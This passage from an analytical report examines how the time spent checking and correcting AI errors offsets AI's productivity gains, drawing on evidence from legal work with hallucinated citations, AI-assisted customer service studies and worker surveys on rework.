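| Hallucinations in the submitted work | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, except that o1-preview made students more accurate when they analysed a single document supplied with the task.

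If every student finished every task, each column covers about 254 pieces of work, and the work done with o1-preview had roughly 2.8 more hallucinations per hundred tasks than the work done without AI. That difference could be chance. If hallucinations occurred independently and the groups did not really differ, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would happen about 12% of the time. vLex, which made Vincent, advertised that its users' work had even fewer hallucinations than that of students working without AI, but the difference was only one hallucination.

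Suppose o1-preview saved 30 minutes on an average task (a hypothetical figure). The seven extra hallucinations would then cancel out the total time saved if each took about 18 hours to deal with. A supervisor who notices an invented case can remove it much faster than that, but if the case reaches a judge, sorting out the consequences could easily take longer.

The trial's productivity figures are less useful for this purpose. *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), the trial's registration, defines productivity as overall quality divided by minutes. Overall quality is the average of five scores from 1 to 7, only one of which is for accuracy. If a memo would score 6 on all five, but an invented case that the student didn't notice cuts its accuracy score to 2, overall quality falls from 6 to 5.2, or 13%. A student who saved more than 13% of the time by not looking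 up the case would count as more productive.

The reported productivity gains with Vincent, 38% to 115%, are also larger than the average changes in time and quality suggest. Even the biggest time saving and the biggest quality improvement together would raise productivity by only about 83%. The reported gains are probably higher because averaging each student's ratio gives heavy weight to those who finished very quickly, some of whom may have checked very little. *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, published by Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives figures from the later journal version, which covered 137 students and found gains of 50% to 130%.

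### What the students had reason to check

Students in both trials reported one total time for each task. The total included any time they spent looking up sources before handing in their work, but they didn't report checking time separately.

Students in the first trial had little reason to check as a practising lawyer would. They received a flat $300, so extra care earned them nothing. The instructions told them to imagine a client who was worried about fees, and to stop when they felt comfortable giving the work to a supervising lawyer. A junior lawyer might well stop at the same point, but the supervisor would then spend time reading the work, and the trial did not measure that time. A lawyer who signs a filing, by contrast, has no colleague to catch mistakes afterwards. However, the training told students to think through each assignment before turning to GPT-4, which may have made them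 more careful than many users.

Newer trials add some evidence about how people use AI's suggestions, but still none about checking time. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a 2026 study by Schwarcz and three colleagues with about 100 students. Those who used AI to combine several legal sources worked faster, and their work was 50% to 70% better. Later, everyone used AI to revise a memo. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse, even though students who had written strong memos on their own should have been well placed to reject bad revisions. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, a summary of an interview with Schwarcz, suggests fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to the AI as explanations.

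There is less evidence from working lawyers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a test by Tan and colleagues in which four software lawyers used an AI tool to check dataset licences. The lawyers saved a lot of time, but Tan and colleagues did not quantify any change in accuracy.

### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the duty to check could cancel much of what lawyers gain from AI. In an article for the University of Auckland, he hypothesizes that when AI makes legal work more efficient, the effort needed to verify that work rises correspondingly, so the net value will often be negligible.

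A practising lawyer objects in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that the argument has little direct evidence behind it. The lawyer also points out that firms can use AI for only some parts of a case, so it could fail at legal research and still be useful. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly describes checking as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work.

An example with invented numbers shows when the paradox holds. Suppose a lawyer takes 240 minutes to write a memo without AI, 180 to find and read ten cases and 60 to write. With AI, prompting and editing take 30 minutes, and the remaining time depends on how the lawyer checks the cases.

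| How the lawyer checks the AI's memo | Minutes of checking | Total minutes | Minutes saved | Share of the unchecked saving that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 30 | 210 | 0% |
| Opens a link to each passage and reads it | 60 | 90 | 150 | 29% |
| Also searches for important cases the AI missed | 120 | 150 | 90 | 57% |
| Finds and reads every case from scratch | 180 | 210 | 30 | 86% |

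In the last row, checking takes as long as the research it replaces, so almost none of the saving remains. With links, most of the saving remains. If the lawyer must do everything in the third row to match the accuracy of a handwritten memo, 57% of the time saved by handing over the draft unchecked comes from less checking.

The paradox also weakens when the lawyer drafts from documents they already have. A contract with agreed terms contains no cases to look up, and the lawyer can compare it with the terms in a few minutes. Choi and colleagues' results fit this loosely, since GPT-4 saved the largest share of time on the contract and the smallest on the client memo. But the handbook task needed research and still took 21% less time, and the memo had a five-hour limit, which may have stopped some of the slowest students early and made the saving look smaller.

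Other experiments suggest that showing people the relevant source text helps. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints to read, some with AI summaries and some with passages highlighted by AI. Highlighting cut the time taken by 30% with no measured drop in quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, which cites that result, reports a randomised trial using debt-collection cases, in which courts can issue default judgments if the person being sued doesn't respond. Reviewers using a tool that highlighted passages and cited the documents it relied on became both faster and more accurate, so none of the time they saved came from less checking.

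These reviewers had a fixed set of documents, so the experiments don't show how links would help in open-ended research. Clio claims that with links to verified sources, lawyers can often review the authority behind a claim in seconds. A lawyer may be able to confirm that a case exists in that time, but reading it takes longer. Clio acknowledges that when tools retrieve sources, the concern shifts from invented cases toward real ones that are misdescribed.

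*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, 2025) tested legal research tools that retrieve sources. Lexis+ AI, the best of them, answered 65% of the queries accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The queries were difficult and the tools have since changed, but newer models have not always been better. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and found that GPT-5.1, released in 2025, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. OpenAI has since released better models, so current rates may be lower.

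The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 allows lawyers to check less when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026). But most lawyers have no such tests to consult, so they must verify everything or accept a risk they can't estimate. By the 3/*n* rule given earlier, a firm would have to check about 300 citations without finding an error to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. It might then have to repeat the test, because vendors keep changing their models.

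Proposed rules may leave less room for such judgments. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A Texas proposal would make anyone who signs a filing vouch that its citations, quotations and descriptions of rulings are not fabricated. If lawyers comply fully, these rules would reduce AI's time savings in court work. But lawyers might sign without checking, and as *From Process to Evidence* points out, a certificate can't show whether a review was effective.

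### Counting court decisions about invented citations

*AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions from around the world in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

Charlotin's database contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill. It had 1,352 cases in April 2026 and 116 when the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote about it in May 2025. Some of this growth may come from older decisions that Charlotin added later, and from judges who have learned to look for invented cases.

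Vaquill counted 885 US entries for people representing themselves and 587 that involved a lawyer. Entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and reached 361 by 10 October 2026, a pace of about 465 a year. The two groups probably skipped the check for different reasons. A lawyer has training, a duty to check and usually a legal database, while someone without a lawyer may have none of these. People representing themselves might also never have written a legal argument without AI, in which case AI didn't replace any earlier checking.

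The list can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. If US lawyers had submitted 100,000 AI-assisted filings in 2026 by October, that year's 361 entries would be 0.36% of them, but if they had submitted ten million, the share would be 0.0036%. The list also omits false citations that people produced without AI, so it can't provide a human error rate for comparison. The four hallucinations in work by students assigned to work without AI suggest that this rate isn't zero, unless some of those students broke the rules and used it.

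Detection is also uneven. An error reaches the list only if a judge or an opponent looks up the citation, notices the problem and mentions it, and a court then writes about it. An invented case is the easiest mistake to prove, which may be partly why fabricated citations are the most common type in Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. If AI leads a lawyer to overlook a better argument, the client may lose without anyone learning why, and that error of judgment won't appear on the list. The list also leaves out mistakes in contracts and private advice, which a judge may never read.

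### Who paid when lawyers skipped the check

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. They would have found this out if they had looked the cases up before filing. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, citing their "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court. He imposed a $5,000 penalty, which they paid, but that amount doesn't measure the harm to others that he also described. The ABA Journal's *Will Generative AI Ever Fix Its Hallucination Problem?* notes that this harm included wasted time, possible injury to the client and damage to the reputation of courts.

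The consequences were much larger in a 2026 case, also in a New York federal court. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a lawyer submitted filings with false AI-generated citations, again without the check that would have caught them. The judge first imposed sanctions that ended the case, which presumably left the client worse off. He later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the problem, after they had tried to collect the money directly and, the judge said, been given the "runaround". The opposing lawyers therefore bore the cost of the missing check until the court made the lawyer repay them, and the court spent time on both orders.

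Courts don't always make lawyers who file fabricated citations reimburse their opponents. *Is this Citation on Point?* describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in 2025, in which the court declined to award the opposing lawyers any sanctions. They had not alerted the court to the fabricated citations and seem to have learned of them only when the court raised the matter. The paper suggests lawyers may increasingly have to verify their opponents' citations as well as their own, though the law on this is unsettled. If so, one lawyer's use of AI would add checking time at another firm, and studies of the first lawyer's productivity would not count that time.

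Lawyers sometimes fail to check a brief against the trial record, as well as failing to look up the cases it cites. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal after ChatGPT made up police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Output from legal research tools also needs checking. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that errors remain a risk even with products from trusted legal suppliers.

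Sanctions are a poor measure of the harm done by an error that checking missed, because judges also consider how the lawyer behaved afterwards. The largest US amount in Vaquill's count, $110,204, came from an Oregon case in which the court found that deleting the fake citations while keeping the legal claims they supported was a cover-up. The median was $3,000 among the 158 US lawyer entries with a dollar figure above $1.

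A $3,000 sanction may not be enough to make checking worthwhile for a lawyer who cares only about money. In the invented memo example, skipping the full check saves three hours, worth $900 at an invented rate of $300 an hour. The sanction would outweigh that saving only if the lawyer had more than a 30% chance of receiving it. But some lawyers also face suspension or lose clients, and those who bill by the hour may gain nothing from finishing sooner.

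## Customer service, where the customer may find the error

Opposing lawyers have a reason to look up a false citation, but a customer who gets a wrong answer about a refund has no opponent to check it and may discover the mistake only when the money doesn't arrive. Support centres use AI either to suggest replies to a human agent, who decides what to send, or to answer the customer directly. In the second case the firm has removed the human check by design, as the Swedish screening trial did with most second readings. But unlike the trial, the firm has no equivalent of a cancer registry in which to find errors later.

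### Suggested replies at a software company

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat for a company that sells business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and helped small US firms with matters such as payroll and taxes. An assistant built on GPT-3, a 2020 model, suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

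The company could train only a few agents at a time, so members of the same team got the tool in different months, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. This staggered rollout gave the researchers a comparison group.

| Measure | Average before AI | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 |
| Chats per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
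| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points, not statistically significant |
| Customer satisfaction (net promoter score) | 80 | No meaningful change |
| Share of chats in which the customer asked for a manager | About 6% | Down by almost a quarter |

The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth had no significant gain, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool may have distracted the best agents, or led them to accept adequate suggestions instead of writing something better. Their chats were no shorter than before, so if they did take less care, it saved them little time.

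Outages of the AI system provide some evidence that the time savings did not come from agents sending suggestions unread. Agents had no suggestions to accept during outages, yet those who had used the tool still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they had it. The researchers infer that agents had learned from the suggestions. However, outages were rare and the estimates are noisy. The company also had no resolution data for individual chats, so agents may have worked faster but less carefully during outages.

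### What the quality measures miss

The software company used an algorithm to judge whether agents had resolved their chats, based on the text and the customer's later contacts. Agents who rushed and left problems unsolved should therefore have had lower resolution rates. The drop in requests for a manager is also reassuring, because customers tend to ask for one when they doubt the agent.

All these measures depend largely on the customer noticing an error. A business owner who gets a confident but wrong answer about payroll tax may thank the agent, give a high score and not contact the company again until a penalty notice arrives months later. The assistant also made agents' English more fluent, which could lead customers to trust an answer whether or not it was right. Only an audit of the answers would find such errors, and the study didn't include one. If AI led to one more unnoticed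 wrong answer in every hundred chats, and each took about six hours to fix, the time spent fixing them would cancel the 3.7 minutes saved per chat.

*Generative AI in Action*, the Alibaba experiment mentioned earlier, gave a randomly chosen half of 5,940 new agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Access to the assistant made chats about 1% shorter and raised ratings by 0.04 points out of 5. About 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days, and the assistant had almost no effect on that share. But if a repeat chat takes as long as an average one, a rise of about one percentage point in that share would have cancelled the time saved.

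Among the agents rated highest before the experiment, repeat contacts did rise, by 0.9 points, and chats got no shorter. The researchers attribute this to interruptions. When these agents used the assistant, they spent more time in other customers' chats and replied more slowly, and most of the extra repeat contacts came within ten minutes. The highest-rated agents also used fewer suggestions than the lowest-rated agents, so heavy reliance on the AI doesn't explain the increase.

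Still, agents seem to have done little to screen the suggestions. They sent suggestions unchanged about three times as often as they edited them. The lowest-rated agents used a suggestion in 40.4% of chats when the AI's diagnosis matched the one they recorded at the end, and in 37.0% when it didn't. For the highest-rated agents, the figures were 19.7% and 15.5%. If agents had been good at spotting wrong diagnoses, these gaps would have been much larger.

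A mismatch doesn't always mean the AI was wrong, and an agent may learn what the problem is only after sending the first suggestion. In a live chat, the customer can correct a wrong diagnosis straight away. That may be one reason weak screening did not lead to more repeat contacts, though it means customers were doing some of the checking.

### How a customer who gives up can count as a success

When AI answers a customer alone, the firm needs a way to decide whether the problem was resolved. It could ask the customer or have someone inspect the answer. It takes less work to count a problem as resolved if the customer neither asks for a person nor comes back within a set number of days, but that rule also counts problems as resolved when customers give up or believe a wrong answer.

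The example below uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. A contact with a human agent costs the firm $6 and one with AI costs $1. Human agents solve 80% of problems at the first contact and AI solves 60%. Any customer who comes back reaches a human agent, who solves the problem.

| Who answers 100 customers first | Recorded as resolved at first contact | Actually solved in the end | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
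|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agents; all 20 unsolved customers return | 80 | 100 | $720 | $7.20 |
| AI; all 40 unsolved customers return | 60 | 100 | $340 | $3.40 |
| AI; 20 unsolved customers return and 20 give up | 80 | 80 | $220 | $2.75 |

AI costs a sixth as much per contact as human agents, but repeat contacts raise its cost per solved problem to almost half of theirs. When 20 customers give up, the firm records the same resolution rate for AI as for human agents, and AI's cost per solved problem falls because nobody has to help those customers. The firm saves $500 compared with using human agents, but 20 problems remain unsolved. If each unsolved problem costs the customer more than $25, customers lose more than the firm saves.

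### AI that answers customers itself

The best evidence on this second use also comes from Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 experiment with 647 workers on Taobao, the company's shopping platform. For a randomly chosen group of workers, AI handled chats about standard problems by itself. These chats made up about 6% of all chats in the study. Each worker could watch them and take over, and a monitoring program alerted the worker when one seemed to be going wrong. The other workers handled the same kinds of problem themselves.

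Chats about these standard problems were about 15% shorter with AI, and customers rated them 0.41 points lower out of 5. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval: −0.6 to 5.2). This rise was statistically significant when Wang and colleagues analysed the same data by the hour instead of by the day, so their conclusion that AI did not materially affect whether problems were solved is too confident. But even a rise of 5.2 points would cancel only about a third of the reduction in chat time, if a repeat chat takes as long as the first.

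A worker took over in 65% of the chats that AI started. The table compares each group of AI chats with similar chats that people handled from the start. It shows changes in time as percentages, converted from the paper's differences in logarithms.

| What happened in the AI chat | Share of AI chats | Chat time | Customers returning within seven days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
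| Worker took over because the AI couldn't handle the problem | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker stepped in before any alert | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.52 |
| Worker took over after an alert that the customer was frustrated | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

When AI finished a chat alone, customers were much less satisfied but no more likely to return. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the AI's way of communicating. Customers who gave up would produce the same pattern, though, and the study doesn't show which explanation is right. The comparison also favours AI, because these were the chats in which neither the worker nor the monitoring program had intervened. They were probably easier than the human chats the researchers matched them with, even though the two groups were similar on the characteristics measured.

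Keeping a person available does not guarantee a useful check. Human supervision worked well for technical problems but badly for frustrated customers. When customers were frustrated, workers took over late and then wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other chats.

The chats that workers still handled also improved, which a study of the AI's chats alone would have missed. With the AI taking some of their work, workers switched less often between their remaining customers. Those chats became about 2% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. Across all chats, time fell by about 3%, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts. At this small scale, handing simple problems to AI therefore seems to have been mostly a real efficiency gain for the service as a whole, even though the customers who got the AI were less happy.

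### When auditors know the right answer

Auditors can ask questions themselves to find wrong answers that customers would believe. Canada's Auditor General tested the Canada Revenue Agency, the national tax authority, this way, making 167 calls to its contact centres between February and May 2025. Human agents answered only 17% of general questions about individual taxes accurately, according to Global News' *CRA gave accurate tax info to 17% of individual callers* (2025). For questions about business taxes and benefits, To Do Canada's *Auditor General Says CRA Call Centres Provide Inaccurate, Delayed Service* reports an accuracy rate of just over 54%. Accuracy made up only 9% of agents' performance scores.

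The auditors also asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, and publicly available online AI tools six questions. Charlie got two right and the public tools got five, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025). According to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), Charlie follows fixed rules and, unlike the public tools, does not generate new text.

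Six questions are too few for a precise comparison. A tool that gets five of six right could have a true accuracy as low as 36%, and the agents may have faced harder questions. Even so, 36% is about twice the agents' accuracy on individual taxes. Replacing human answers with AI ones adds errors only if the human answers were more accurate, and few firms publish how often their agents are right.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

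Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made some of the best-known claims about AI in customer service. It announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024). Klarna said conversations took two minutes on average, compared with 11, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%.

A fall in repeat enquiries is the right kind of evidence, because it suggests that Klarna didn't save time by leaving more problems unsolved. But the 25% drop was reported without a starting rate or a control group. It could mean a fall from 20% of customers to 15%, or from 4% to 3%, and customers who gave up instead of asking again would add to the drop. The chatbot may also have handled the simplest questions, which would make its conversations shorter regardless of how well it worked.

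In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". Fortune (2025) reported that Klarna would invest in human support and hire freelance agents. Siemiatkowski promised customers could always reach a person, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

Klarna kept using AI, however. That November it said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, as GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reports. By February 2026 Siemiatkowski expected the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, according to Fortune (2026). The remark about quality included no figures, so it is unclear whether customers had been getting wrong answers or just disliked talking to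 a machine.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" on its enquiries line. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. After the union took the dispute to the workplace tribunal, the bank apologised and let the workers stay. It confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed the jobs.

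The bank's own figure was a weak basis for the cuts. On a 38-hour week, 2,000 calls would fill 45 full-time jobs only if each call took about 51 minutes. The case shows that a firm can overestimate how much work AI has removed, but not how often the bot gave wrong answers, because the dispute was about the number of calls. If the union is right about the overtime, some of the work supposedly saved had moved to colleagues.

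### Who pays for a wrong answer

The small-claims ruling *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes a chatbot error and its consequences for a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for about 1,630 Canadian dollars and applied within a week, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

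Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt, and that the chatbot had linked to another page of the website that gave the correct rule. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

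The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The award included nothing for the months Moffatt had spent exchanging emails with the airline, or for the wait for a ruling, which came 15 months after the flights. Moffatt had also found the error for the company. In those emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

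Liability gives a firm a reason to check its chatbot's answers only to the extent that customers notice errors and claim for their losses. If ten passengers had each lost $650 because of the same wrong answer and only one had claimed, the airline would have paid $650 in damages for $6,500 of losses.

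## What workers report about time saved, checking and rework

Economists who forecast AI's effect on a whole country rely on surveys in which workers estimate their own time savings, or on chat transcripts from which an AI model estimates the savings. Both methods cover far more work than any experiment, but the estimates can be wrong. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

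### What a question about time saved measures

The US estimate that AI saves 2.2% of all work hours comes from asking AI users how much longer the past week's work would have taken without it. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, users choose from brackets ranging from less than one additional hour to more than four, and nonusers count as having saved no time.

Suppose a report takes an hour by hand, and with AI it takes 10 minutes of prompting and 20 of checking. A worker who follows the wording of the question will report saving 30 minutes, which already accounts for the checking. A worker who leaves out the checking and compares the hour of typing with the 10 minutes of prompting will report saving 50. The data don't show which comparison people made.

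This question can't record the time a colleague later spends repairing the report, although a survey of the whole workforce could in principle do so. Colleagues who don't use AI are counted as saving no time, and the answer brackets for AI users don't include hours lost.

The national time saving has grown mainly because more people use AI. According to The FRED Blog, the share of employed adults who used AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, a national saving of 2.2% of work hours equals 5.6% of users' hours, barely more than the 5.4% that users reported in November 2024. AI models improved a great deal over that period, but newer users may have less to gain, or people may be giving AI harder work that takes longer to check.

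*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found a smaller saving in Denmark, 2.8% of users' hours. It surveyed about 25,000 workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to help, such as marketing, accounting and teaching. Respondents who ticked "saved time at work" in a list of benefits then chose their average saving on days when they used a chatbot: less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, or more than an hour. The question didn't mention checking, and again nobody could report losing time.

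Danish users reported saving an average of 25 minutes on each day they used a chatbot, but the typical user did so only every third or fourth day. The Danish figure of 2.8% of work hours also covers anyone who had ever used a chatbot for work, while the US figure covers people who had done so in the past week, which may explain part of the gap. Savings ranged from 0.6% of hours among teachers whose schools did not encourage chatbots to 6.8% among marketing staff whose employers did. Humlum and Vestergaard cite research on Microsoft's Copilot suggesting that people overstate such savings, in which case 2.8% is an upper bound.

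*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) updated the study in March 2026 but used the same late-2024 survey, so the 2.8% still describes that period. Payroll records through December 2024 showed no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. RFBerlin, which published the update, warns that surveys alone may overstate AI's reach. But unchanged hours are weak evidence that surveys overstate it, because 85% of chatbot users said they used the time they saved for other tasks.

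Consultancies report much larger savings. In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), 52% of 8,989 regular AI users said they saved at least eight hours a week. Even if the other 48% saved nothing, the average would be more than four hours, about twice what US users report. Regular users have presumably found tasks that AI does well, so their average is a poor basis for forecasting everyone's savings.

### Time saved without more output

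For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Bank of Korea economists Donghyun Suh and Samil Oh surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 about output as well as time. Respondents picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation and reported how AI had changed the weekly hours they spent on each. Unlike respondents in the US and Danish surveys, they could report an increase in hours.

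Among people who had used AI in the past week, working time fell by 3.8% on average, although about half reported little or no change. Across all workers the saving was 1.4%, matching an early US estimate quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-assisted time saved at work so far* (2025). Respondents also rated how much they now produced in each task, with their output before AI set at 100. These ratings had almost no correlation with time saved (0.008). If people had turned saved time into extra work, those who saved most should have reported the largest increases.

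Suh and Oh think workers took much of the gain as leisure on the job. Many salaried employees have a fixed amount to do, so finishing early gives them a longer break and leaves their output unchanged. The share of users' time at work spent on breaks and idle time rose by 1.3 percentage points, which seems too small to account for the whole saving. If people stayed at work as long as before, a 3.8% cut in active work would match that rise only if active work had filled about a third of the day. Some people may also have gone home earlier.

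By contrast, fewer than 10% of Danish workers said they would use saved time for breaks or leisure. But the Danish survey asked what people expected to do if a chatbot saved them time, and some may not have wanted to admit they would take more breaks. The Korean survey asked separately for total hours and hours actually worked, so nobody had to describe themselves as idle.

The near-zero correlation could also come partly from inaccurate guesses. Respondents estimated two changes from memory, and random errors in either one pull a correlation towards zero. More than a third of users (36.1%) said their output had fallen, often because they weren't used to the tools. A correlation near zero doesn't mean that average output stayed the same.

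The result reveals little about checking. Someone who skipped a check and took a break would give the same answers as someone whose tool did the job faster and just as well. Suh and Oh list verification among the frictions that can use up AI's gains, but the output question measured volume, so a faulty report counted as much as a correct one.

### Hours spent checking and redoing AI's work

Software companies have paid for several surveys that ask directly about checking. Workday (2026), which sells personnel and finance software, reported that nearly 40% of the time AI saves is spent correcting errors, rewriting and verifying. HR Dive puts the figure at roughly 37% and adds that highly engaged employees lost an estimated 1.5 weeks a year to fixing AI output. Workday blames generic AI tools and presents its own products as the alternative, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

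A survey by Foxit, which sells PDF software, found an even larger burden, according to a summary on Slashdot. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week fixing “AI workslop”* (2026) covers a survey by Zapier, which sells tools for automating office work. The Executive Brief's *UK workers lose 5.8 hours weekly botsitting* reports on British workers. *Survey: 26% of AI Time Savings Is Spent Reviewing Output* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey of small and medium-sized businesses by the website Tech.co.

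| Survey | Who answered | Reported benefit | Reported checking and rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday, November 2025 | 3,200 AI users at companies with revenue of at least $100 million | 85% save one to seven hours a week | About 37% of the time saved |
| Foxit, desk workers | 1,000 people in the US and UK | 3.6 hours a week | 3 hours 50 minutes a week |
| Foxit, executives | 400 people in the US and UK | 4.6 hours a week | 4 hours 20 minutes a week |
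| Zapier, published January 2026 | More than 1,100 AI users at US companies | 92% feel more productive | 58% spend at least three hours a week, 35% at least five |
| "Botsitting" | 1,500 UK workers | About 12 hours a week | 5.8 hours a week |
| Tech.co, published April 2026 | Small and medium-sized businesses | Not comparable | 26% of the time spent using AI |

Foxit subtracted the time people spent checking from the time they said they saved, and concluded that executives gain 16 minutes a week and desk workers lose 14. These results are right only if people ignored checking when they estimated their savings. If the desk workers had already allowed for it, they do save 3.6 hours a week, and Foxit counted the checking twice. Workday's estimate has the same ambiguity.

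The categories don't match either. "Botsitting" includes restarting failed sessions and giving the tool information it should have retained, neither of which is checking. Tech.co presents its 26% as a share of the time spent using AI in the article, but as a share of the time saved in the headline. If a firm spends five hours using AI and saves ten, that would mean 1.3 hours of rework by the article's definition and 2.6 by the headline's.

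Despite these problems, people in different countries and kinds of firm report spending substantial time reviewing and repairing AI's work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that workers have simply stopped checking. In Workday's survey, 77% of daily AI users said they review AI-generated work at least as carefully as work done by people. That leaves up to 23% who review it less carefully, and people tend to overrate their own diligence.

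The Danish survey, which was independent of software companies, offers some support. Humlum and Vestergaard sorted workers' descriptions of new tasks that AI had created, and found that 35% of the AI-related ones involved reviewing AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Only about 8% to 17% of chatbot users reported any new tasks, depending on how their employers promoted chatbots, so perhaps only 3% to 6% of users had this kind of work. Some people who had saved no time also had more to do. About 4% of those who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI. Among teachers the share was 10%, and their extra work was mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

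Like Sonar's survey of developers, these surveys have no figure for how much checking workers did before they started using AI, so they can't show whether AI has increased or reduced it.

### Work that reaches colleagues unread

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a leadership coaching company, popularised the word "workslop" for AI output that shifts effort to its recipient. Workslop looks polished but has little substance, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). It might be a long memo that never answers the question, or a report that leaves out context the reader needs.

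BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers. It found that 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and that each incident took about two hours to resolve. BetterUp put the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 53% of employees admitted to sending it at least some of the time. This is fairly good evidence that some people pass on AI's work without a proper check, because senders have little reason to admit to something they didn't do. Recipients' reports are weaker evidence, since recipients may be quick to blame AI for a bad memo.

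The two hours overstate what AI added, because people also send each other bad work without it. In *Stop the workslop*, BetterUp researcher Alex Liebscher told Jacobs that an incident takes about 20 minutes longer than it would have if the sender had not used AI. BetterUp's dollar figures seem to include the full two hours. Counting only the extra 20 minutes would cut the estimated annual cost for a company of 10,000 from $9 million to about $1.5 million.

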